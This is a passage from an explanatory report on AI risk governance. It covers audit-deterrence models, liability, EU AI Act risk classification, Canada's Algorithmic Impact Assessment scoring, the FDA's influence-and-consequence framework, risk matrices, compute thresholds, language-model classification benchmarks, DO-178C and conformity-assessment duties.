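In Srivastava's simple model of deliberate abuse, a person who cares only about expected payoff will cheat if the chance of detection is below a threshold. The threshold is the gain from cheating minus the payoff from honesty, divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. With a gain of 2, a penalty of 3 and an honest payoff of 0.3, it is 34%, so a light review that catches half of all cheats deters as well as a deep audit that catches 90%. Doubling the penalty to 6 would lower the threshold to about 21%, and an even weaker check would be enough. But cheats will try to hide the evidence,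 so a review may catch them much less often than it catches honest mistakes.

Economists and computer scientists have built fuller models of how much to audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers applicants who may lie about their assets because they know that only some of them will be audited. In its model, higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help both the body that commissions the audits and society. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies people who improve or fake their details to satisfy an algorithm, and concludes that the best amount of auditing is usually less than the maximum. It also shows that a firm and a planner acting for society would choose different mixes of detection and penalty. Both models concern checking people who supply information to a decision-maker, so they apply to AI vendors only by analogy.

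*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a vendor that decides how much to spend on reducing harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the system. In the model, a finite increase in auditing can always make the vendor willing to reduce harm to the level that is best for society, and no increase is needed if existing scrutiny is strong enough. To calculate the increase for a real vendor, a regulator would have to know the vendor's cost of reducing harm, which the vendor has an incentive to exaggerate.

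### Who bears the loss

So far the employer has paid for the check and suffered the loss, but usually part of the loss falls on someone else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend before trial. Its biases are more likely to harm the defendants than the courts that buy it. Some harms are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and some may be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

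Suppose an unfit sifting tool would cause £10m of harm, of which the employer would bear £1m and rejected applicants the rest. The £1m row of the table applies to the employer, for whom doing no check is cheapest, but the £10m row applies to society as a whole, for which the deep audit is cheapest. An employer that correctly adds up only its own costs will therefore skip the audit, making itself £0.30m better off and society as a whole £0.51m worse off. The employer might also get less from an audit than the table assumes, because an auditor it pays could be slow to find fault.

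Liability law can move some of the loss back to the employer. Courts in some countries judge negligence by the Hand formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the probability of harm times the size of the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution that would have prevented it. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes adding the social benefit of AI to the cost of the precaution, so that liability does not discourage innovation. This resembles the lost-benefit term in the calculation above, but it goes too far, because a check deprives society only of the benefit of the fit systems it wrongly rejects. Counting the whole benefit of AI against every precaution would excuse a company that skipped a £20,000 review.

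Insurers would pay for the failures of AI systems, so they could also push companies to check those systems. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this pressure can extend only as far as liability does. An insurer has no reason to demand an audit for harms its customer will never have to pay for. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have also tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

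In a model by Guerreiro and his co-authors, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it first on a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. Developers test and release in ways that are not best for society, because they do not bear all the harm to other people and are more optimistic about the risks. The standard economic remedy, a tax equal to the harm, fails in this model because a developer's response depends on its private beliefs about the risk, which the regulator cannot see.

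In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that mandatory testing alone was not enough either, but that combining it with liability came close to the social optimum when tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, the regulator instead decides first whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then uses the trial results to decide whether to allow general release. In the model, this reaches the social optimum even if the regulator does not know what developers believe.

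However, the regulator needs its own estimate of the risk, and the model leaves out any fixed cost of testing. According to the paper, such a cost would mean that some systems were neither tested nor released. The model is therefore better at showing who should decide on a trial than whether a £300,000 audit is worth buying.

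## How the risk of a use is scored

A regulator that cannot estimate a system's expected loss can still sort uses into a few levels and set checks for each level. The EU lists uses that its legislators consider dangerous. Canada's federal government adds up points from a questionnaire. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed combining a judgement of how much an AI model influences a decision with a judgement of how bad a wrong decision would be. All of these methods make it possible to assign a level before the system has harmed anyone, and without the probabilities needed to calculate expected loss.

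### Why the use matters more than the technique

As the CDEI recognised, the risk of harm from an AI system depends on who uses it, on whom and for what purpose. For example, a psychiatrist could follow a patient between appointments using smartwatch software that infers mood from heart rate. An employer could use the same software to find out which staff are unhappy, but the EU's AI Act bans this except for medical or safety reasons.

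*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) describes each use by five components, taken from earlier research on risk assessment under the Act: the domain, the purpose, the capability, the AI user who operates the system and the AI subject it affects. Only the capability is about the technology. For the employer's sifting tool, the domain is recruitment, the purpose is to shorten a pile of applications, the user is a personnel manager and the subjects are the applicants. The lower-risk use, suggesting training courses to staff, has a different purpose and different subjects but the same capability.

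The risk can also rise while the software stays the same. An employer that bought the tool to suggest courses might later use its rankings to decide whom to make redundant, and the original assessment would not cover that use.

The principle has exceptions. The Act lists emotion recognition in general as high-risk, presumably because legislators saw few harmless ways to use it. The psychiatrist's use is therefore legal but probably high-risk.

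### Lists: the EU AI Act

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the Act's classification rules into a decision tree for company staff who are not lawyers. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Check that the Act applies. The software must meet the Act's definition of an AI system and have a connection to the EU. Some uses, such as military ones, are exempt.
2. Check for banned practices, such as social scoring.
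3. Check EU product law. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside conformity assessment under one of 20 EU laws.
4. Check the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement. These are high-risk unless an exemption applies.
5. Check for transparency duties, which cover chatbots and software that generates images, among other things.

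A system that matches none of the steps is low-risk. The levels can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk at step 4 and has transparency duties at step 5.

Article 6 of the Act contains four exemptions from the Annex III list. In recruitment, they might cover software that:

- puts CVs into a standard format (a narrow procedural task)
- improves the wording of feedback that a recruiter has already written (improving the result of finished human work)
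- alerts a manager when a recruiter's past decisions depart from the usual pattern, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a human properly reviews them
- translates applications before a recruiter reads them (a preparatory task)

Such software is exempt on the grounds that it does not materially influence who gets the job. But no exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. A sifting tool that ranks applicants does this, so it stays high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

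Even when classification starts with a list, the vendor may decide whether its own system qualifies for an exemption. It must document its reasons, but it also saves money if the system is exempt.

Lists usually let a buyer predict the level, and they leave the main value judgement to legislators rather than to a company with a product to sell. But they are crude. A bakery that screens 20 job applications a year gets the same level as a retailer that screens a million. A harmful use that nobody thought of is not rated high-risk until somebody amends the list, and the European Commission can add uses only within the areas that Annex III already covers.

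### Points: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they plan to automate an administrative decision, or part of one, and again before the system goes into use. The scoring rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026. Officials answer 65 questions about risk:

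| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

They also answer 41 questions about mitigation, such as whom they consulted and how people can challenge a decision. These answers are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The Treasury Board calls the result the current score. Level I runs from 0% to 25% of the maximum, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

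Suppose a department scores 48 points for risk. This is 28% of 169, which puts the system at Level II. If the department also scores at least 62 for mitigation, the deduction reduces 48 to 40.8, or 24%, and the system drops to Level I.

The example assumes that the current score sets the level. The Treasury Board does not say this outright and refers only to the project's "score percentage". However, this is the most natural reading of the rules, and a user who asked on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for clearer guidance also expressed the bands in terms of the current score.

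The deduction can lower the level by one step at most, and only when the score is not far above a boundary. A department gets the full deduction with 62 mitigation points and none with 61. A department just short of 62 therefore has a good reason to look for one more point, even if the extra measure does little for the people affected.

A bigger weakness is that minor points can outweigh serious ones. A system that scored the maximum for project, decision and impact but nothing in the other areas would have 82 points, or 49%, which is Level II and officially a "moderate impact". A system with the maximum for only system, algorithm and data would have 87 points, or 51%, and reach Level III without any points for its effects on people. No real system would have either score, but the same arithmetic applies to less extreme cases. Lists avoid this problem because a single match is enough.

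The Treasury Board also tells officials who do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score, so missing information lowers the risk level. Officials know least at the start of the design phase, when the result is meant to guide their choice of safeguards. The repeat assessment should correct this, but only if they have found the answers by then.

### A Canadian assessment, answer by answer

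Canada publishes completed assessments, so outsiders can check the answers. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model meant to reduce a backlog of employment insurance recalculations. The department receives about 300,000 of these a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise a claimant's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the "no change" cases and officers can work on the others.

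The raw score was 30, which made the system Level I. Of those points, 18 came from questions about data. Using personal information, using several data sources and connecting to other IT systems each added four. The department added only seven points for the system's effects, one for each question about how reversible, how long-lasting and how serious they would be.

Several of the answers are open to challenge. The department chose "partial automation", where a system supports an officer. But if the department closes a case because the model predicts no change, the model comes close to making the decision, apart from random spot checks and any enquiry from the claimant. The department also answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. It gave two ratings of "little to no impact", one for the effects on people's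 rights and one for the effects on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, and justified both with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog.

These answers matter because the score was close to the next level. According to the GitHub user, the maximum score was then 126 and Level II began at 32. If the department used that scale, two more points would have raised the level to II.

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes several changes to the scale. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions instead of 65. A second set of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system with almost the same stated purpose, gives a raw score of 27 but puts the system at Level II. A score of 27 can reach 26%, the minimum for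 Level II, only if the maximum is about 105 or less, so officials probably used another version of the questionnaire. Comparing only the raw scores would rank the two systems in the wrong order.

Scores in the middle of a band are less likely to change level when the maximum score changes. Canada's immigration department (IRCC, 2023) reported a raw score of 52 for one of its systems. This is 41% of a maximum of 126 and 31% of a maximum of 169, so the system is Level II on either scale.

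According to its start page, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* had around 80 questions and took 35 minutes or more to complete. A questionnaire this short is a reasonable way to decide which systems need a closer look, but it is weak evidence that a particular system is safe.

### Influence and consequence: the FDA's framework

The FDA's framework covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The agency set it out in January 2025 in draft guidance called *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. A drug company first states the question it wants to answer. It then describes what the model will do and what other evidence it will use. Next, it rates the risk on two factors:

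- Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong.

The company then plans and carries out tests in proportion to the risk, documents them and judges whether the model is good enough for the job.

In one FDA example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants to use a model to identify trial participants who are unlikely to react, so that they can go home instead of staying under observation. If the model's output alone determines who goes home, its influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could react far from a hospital. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. The manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the model has less influence.

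The same two factors can separate four ways of using the employer's software:

| | Low consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low influence | Suggests courses that staff can ignore | Highlights skills in applications that a recruiter reads in full |
| High influence | Enrols staff in short courses automatically | Rejects applicants without a recruiter's involvement |

Influence also matters in the other two methods. The Act's exemptions depend on it, and Canadian officials add points according to how far they automate a decision. Under all three methods, a human reviewer may have formal power over a decision but little actual influence. A recruiter who has to read 300 applications in an afternoon, each with a score at the top, may follow the scores. An accurate rating would then put the tool in the bottom right of the table, even if the job description calls for human review.

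### The trouble with risk matrices

A grid that combines two ratings in this way is called a risk matrix. Risk matrices are common in safety management, where the two ratings are usually probability and severity. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small proportion of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it can give the smaller risk the higher rating.

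Suppose, for example, that a risk matrix counts probabilities above 10% and losses above £1m as high. A system with a 9% chance of losing £0.9m is low on both scales, so it is rated low. A system with a 1% chance of losing £2m is high on one scale, so it is rated medium. But the expected loss is £81,000 for the system rated low and £20,000 for the one rated medium. Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than chance when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. This pattern is common in AI, where small errors happen daily and disasters are rare.

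People also disagree about the ratings. David Ball and John Watt, in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), studied how assessors rated hazards in public leisure activities. Different assessors gave the same hazard very different ratings, even after long reflection. Ball and Watt traced much of the disagreement to differences in people's beliefs and worldviews, which more training in using the grid would probably not remove.

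There are some good arguments for keeping matrices. Cox himself recommended using them cautiously and clearly explaining the judgements built into them, rather than abandoning them. If the boundaries are well placed, every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one, so only risks in neighbouring categories can be ranked wrongly. That may be enough for deciding which systems to examine first. The obvious alternative, expected loss, needs probabilities that are usually missing and makes no allowance for losses that would bankrupt an organisation.

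The FDA's framework avoids part of the criticism because it rates a model's influence on a decision rather than its probability of failure. A model can have complete influence over a decision and almost never be wrong. The company rates the risk to decide how much evidence of reliability it needs, so it doesn't have to know the failure rate in advance. Disagreement between assessors is harder to avoid, because "high influence" is as open to interpretation as "high probability".

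### Models with no fixed use

None of these methods works well for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot say who will use it or for what. Regulators therefore classify the model itself by signs of how capable it is.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when the developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. For most language models, this number is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, just above it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold ten times higher,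 at 10²⁶.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Computing power is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler recommended it only as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objected that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power in training. They can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time someone uses it, and the training total doesn't include that.

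The EU's rule allows for some of this by treating the threshold as a default. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not present systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting such risk, based on factors such as how many businesses use it.

AI companies have set a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This kind of threshold is much more closely related to the danger than a count of operations is. But a company can find out whether a model has reached it only by testing the model after training, and if the model fails the test, the testers may not have drawn out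 the ability.

Companies then need a rule for uncertain results. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not confirmed the need. Canadian officials are told to do the opposite and score unknowns as low as possible. Anthropic's rule makes more sense when a mistake could be catastrophic, though it means paying for safeguards that may be unnecessary.

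A model's class does not determine the risk of a use. A model trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations can run a high-risk screening tool, and a low-risk party-game app can run on the most powerful model available.

### How reliably people score

A scoring method is reliable if different people give the same system the same risk level, and accurate if that level is also the right one. Accuracy is harder to test because courts have settled very few cases.

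Schnitzer and colleagues tested their decision tree with 78 people at a company with more than 100,000 employees. In the first phase, 11 of them each classified a real AI system from their work while at least two researchers watched. In the second, the other 67 used the tool alone, with software recording their clicks, and then filled in a questionnaire.

Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the question of whether EU product law required an outside conformity assessment. The answer can depend on the details of any of 20 laws, and even definitions differ. For instance, "safety component" has different meanings in the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules, so an experienced machinery engineer could confidently choose the wrong answer.

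The observed sessions also revealed errors that participants might not notice themselves. When they came to the banned practices, several participants thought about how someone could misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. People found classification hardest when their system had many functions or was still in development. Half of the ten people who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident using the tool on their own.

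The unobserved participants valued access to an expert more highly than any other kind of help, but only six of the 67 clicked to see the expert's contact details. They opened definitions and examples much more often. Most of them may not have needed an expert, or may not have realised that they did.

The study did not compare the 67 answers with a correct classification, so it did not measure how many people got the level right. Its participants also worked for a large company and were classifying their own systems. A small firm would face the same questions, probably with no colleague to ask, and an outsider would have less reason to hope for a low level.

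In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems under the Act. All five rated one of them, a tool that ranks CVs, as high-risk. They disagreed about the other, which outlines organs and other structures in medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body. Three experts rated it high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell.

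So all ten possible pairs of experts agreed about the CV tool, but only three of the ten agreed about the scan tool. The researchers had chosen the scan tool because its classification was debatable, so the result does not show how often experts disagree in general. The experts, none of whom was a lawyer, also saw a risk level proposed by software, which may have made them disagree less than they would have independently. Their classifications of the scan tool still differed widely, from a product that a company could sell after suitable checks to one that it could not sell at all.

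Gaps in the documentation were part of the problem. Of the 44 facts relevant to classification that the software looked for, 38 remained unknown for the CV tool and 39 for the scan tool. One missing fact can matter more than dozens of others. The experts could classify the CV tool without the missing facts because recruitment is on the Act's list. The scan tool's risk level depended on whether predicting body statistics counted as biometric categorisation, and two experts said the documentation did not support that reading.

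### Fixed rules and language models

One response to disagreement is to have a fixed rule set the risk level. In Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues' software, a language model proposes facts from a system's documents, a person can correct them, and an ordinary program then works out the level, so the same facts always produce the same level.

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) takes a similar approach to security. An assessor inspects specified files, such as build logs and vulnerability reports, and scores each security control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules turn the scores into a rating of how feasible each known type of attack would be. Huang and colleagues proved mathematically that strengthening a control never makes the result worse. Canada's questionnaire is scored just as mechanically but has no such guarantee about risk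 as a whole.

In a test on the open-source project KServe, Huang and colleagues raised a set of control scores to the maximum, and the project's overall risk index fell from 198 to 184. The rating of the worst attack did not change, because it depended on controls outside that set. A total can therefore fall while the worst risk remains as serious as before, which is a good reason to report the worst item beside any total.

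Fixed rules guarantee only that the same inputs give the same output. An assessor still has to decide whether to score a control 1 or 2, just as a Canadian official has to decide whether an effect on claimants is small. Huang and colleagues argue that their scoring guide makes this judgment repeatable, but their experiments tested the rules on software projects and did not compare different assessors. Fixed rules do make disagreements easier to locate, because two assessors can compare their answers and see where they differ.

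Other researchers have used a language model to assign the risk level. Constantinides and colleagues had GPT-4 generate 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices and classify them under the AI Act. It rated 80 as high-risk. Two specialists in mobile technology, a legal expert and nine people with legal backgrounds checked the method, and the researchers put its accuracy at over 85%. Because GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions it classified, they were probably clearer than those a busy product manager would supply.

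Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. They had one language model write 339 scenarios to fit four risk levels, then gave a second, fairly small model the relevant articles of the Act and asked it to name each scenario's level. They reported an F1 score for each level, which combines how often the model was right when it named that level with the share of that level's scenarios it found. A perfect score is 1.

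| Intended level | Scenarios | Share the model found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 88% | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% | 0.45 |

The model was correct about 71% of the time overall. Most of its mistakes were overestimates, since it gave about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios a higher level. Davvetas and colleagues say this is because the Act spells out what is prohibited or high-risk but leaves the line between limited and minimal risk to be inferred.

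The scores depend as much on the labels as on the model, so a model that read the law correctly could lose marks. Each scenario's "correct" level was the one the first model was told to aim for, but that model sometimes missed its target. One scenario, a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, could count as either high-risk or prohibited. Davvetas and colleagues also placed scenarios in the limited-risk group partly on the basis of Article 10, a data-quality article that the Act applies to high-risk systems.

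Neither test used a leading model of late 2026, so today's best models may well do better. In Davvetas and colleagues' test, the model overestimated risk at least twice as often as it underestimated it, so a company that followed it would more often have paid for unnecessary checks than skipped necessary ones. But the model missed about eight of the 70 prohibited systems, and a company that built one of those would have broken the law.

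## What each risk level requires

The duties attached to a risk level differ widely between regimes. In aviation, a higher level requires more kinds of proof and more checking by people who did not write the software. In the Canadian government, it requires outside reviewers and approval from more senior officials, but no extra tests. The EU puts most of its duties on a single tier and lets many developers in that tier check their own work.

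### Aviation software

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. Engineers give each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, and how many of those "with independence".

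| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result the developer has to demonstrate, for example that its tests cover every requirement. The number of objectives rises most between Level D and Level C. At Level D, the developer mostly tests the software from the outside, against a description of what the software should do. From Level C, the developer must also check the detailed design and the source code.

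Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independence for 12 more. One of the two extra objectives concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the code. Suppose a line of code releases the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, if the wheels are on the ground, the engines are idling and the pilot has pulled a lever.

- At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. One test with all three conditions true would do.
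- At Level B, each decision must also come out both ways. Two tests would do, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false.
- At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests: one with all three true, then one with each condition false in turn.

If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the software would pass both Level B tests but fail three of the four Level A tests.

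In DO-178C, independence means only that the person who checks a piece of work must not be the person who produced it. The two can be colleagues, so a company could meet all 30 Level A objectives that require independence with its own staff. That would be first-party assurance, although the aviation authority oversees the process.

The standard fits machine learning badly. Its coverage rules assume that software does different things by running different lines of code, but a neural network runs much the same lines for every input, and its behaviour depends on its weights. A single job application might run nearly every line of the sifting tool's code and reveal almost nothing about which applicants it rejects.

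### Canada: reviewers and signatures

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making attaches duties to the four levels that come out of its questionnaire. The latest amendments listed in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* date from 24 June 2025 and were meant, among other things, to make senior officials more accountable. The main duties that change with the level are:

| Level | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
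|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister (2024 draft) |
| II | At least one expert | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister (2024 draft) |
| III | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head |
| IV | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no approval for systems at Level I or II. The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require approval from the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme.

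Level II adds a reviewer and an analysis of how the system might affect people differently by gender, age, disability or race. Under the 2024 draft, a client who is refused a benefit must also get an individual explanation that includes the main factors behind the system's output. At Level I, a general description on a website is enough. Level III adds a human decision-maker in every case and recurring technical training for staff. Level IV mainly adds the second expert and the ministers.

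The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires the same testing at every risk level. It lists testing and monitoring among the baseline duties, along with legal advice and a way for people to challenge a decision. A department must therefore test even a Level I system for bias, which is more than many regimes require at their lowest level. For a Level IV system, the directive leaves it to the reviewers and approving officials to ask for more evidence if they think the system needs it.

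How much assurance a peer review adds depends on what the reviewers do. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for the review and expects reviewers to have at least five years of relevant experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts. Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, and they assess the department's documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". A reviewer could therefore approve a bias test without rerunning it. At Level IV, the experts must write at least two independent reports, so a mistake in one may show up as a disagreement with another. At lower levels, several reviewers would combine their findings in a single report.

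The reviewer's first task is to check the questionnaire and confirm the risk level. If the answers do not match the evidence, the review should stop until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. This rule is sensible because an error in the level changes everything that follows. However, it does not apply to Level I, which has no reviewer.

Level I used to require little. The Government of Canada's published results for one Level I system, a machine-learning model for employment insurance work, list "None" as the requirement for training, business continuity and approval. The 2024 draft would have added requirements for approval, basic training and a plain-language notice to clients.

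### The EU: who checks a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act bans the uses in its top risk tier, so no amount of assurance can make them legal. It sets almost no requirements for minimal-risk systems. Some systems have transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Nearly all the other requirements apply to high-risk systems, whose developer (the "provider" in the Act) must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

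In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) counted these requirements by splitting the Act's text into 111 statements and keeping the 87 that imposed a duty on a company. Four people with backgrounds in AI then sorted these by whether they addressed a risk specific to AI, prescribed a process or required a document. Only a minority addressed AI-specific risks. For example, a rule that training data must be representative does so, but a rule that the instructions must include the provider's contact details does not.

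The count makes the tier look more bureaucratic than it may be in practice, because it gives contact details the same weight as representative data, which could take months to collect. Processes and documents can also make a later check possible, since an assessor needs a record of how the developer trained the system. But the count shows that moving a system up to the high-risk tier can add dozens of duties, most of which an auditor could verify without running the system.

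People often assume that an outside body checks every high-risk system before it goes on sale. Article 43 of the Act, which sets the rules for conformity assessment, says otherwise. It has three main routes:

- For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider checks its own system.
- For biometric systems in Annex III, such as those that identify people at a distance, the provider may check its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with legal weight, or common specifications adopted by the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated.
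- For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. This usually involves a notified body.

The vendor of the sifting tool follows the first route. It checks its quality management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to examine the tool before an employer buys it, though authorities can investigate it later.

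A notified body does much more. It audits the quality system, reviews the technical documents and can examine the training and testing data. It can ask for further tests or run its own if the provider's evidence is not good enough, and as a last resort it can access the trained model. Its certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for a product. Two systems at the same risk level can therefore get very different depths of assurance.

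EU legislators decided to limit outside assessment of other systems, at least at first, because professional certifiers mostly had experience with product safety. The Commission can extend the requirement to more Annex III uses later. Who checks a system therefore depends partly on who is available to do it, so a recruitment tool that doesn't require outside assessment is not necessarily less dangerous.

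The biometric route also depends on standards that mostly do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Until standards or common specifications cover all the requirements, a biometric provider cannot qualify for self-assessment. Once they do, some providers will no longer need a notified body, even though their systems will be just as risky.

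### When the EU duties start

The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. It did so in a 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. After those changes, the main dates are:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most other rules, and the start of enforcement
- 2 December 2026: the bans added by the omnibus
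- 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products

The sifting tool's vendor therefore has until December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than the original Act allowed. The duties will not cover a tool already on sale by then unless the vendor significantly changes its design, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

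Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus gave companies more time but left the Act's real problem, excessive demands on high-risk systems, largely untouched. Whether the demands are excessive depends on how much harm they prevent, which nobody can observe before they apply. Her criticism of the delay is stronger, because a company that finds the duties too demanding in 2026 will find most of them just as demanding in 2027, though it should have more standards to work from.

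### General-purpose models: outside evaluation with exceptions

The Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

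The Act does not require an outsider to carry out those evaluations. Independent testing is instead part of a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. Companies that sign the chapter agree, with two exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves.

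One exception covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model the code treats as safe. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could qualify. A company's next flagship usually should not qualify, because companies build flagships to be more capable.

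The other exception applies if the company searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one. The search must start early, and the code gives a public call of 20 working days as an example of a proper one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This avoids blocking a release because no evaluator is available, but it also makes outside testing easiest to skip for the most unusual dangers, which have the fewest experts.

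A company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing does not create a legal presumption of conformity. As the European Parliament explains, only harmonised standards do, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### US federal agencies: one threshold and a waiver

The US government's rules for its own use of AI, set out in the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, have a simpler structure. They single out "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. They would very probably cover a federal agency that used the sifting tool to reject applicants.

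The agency must follow minimum practices for any high-impact use. It has to test the system before deployment in conditions close to real use, write an impact assessment and monitor the system afterwards. It must also train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal and consult users and the public. Somebody in the agency who did not work on the system must review the impact assessment. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements.

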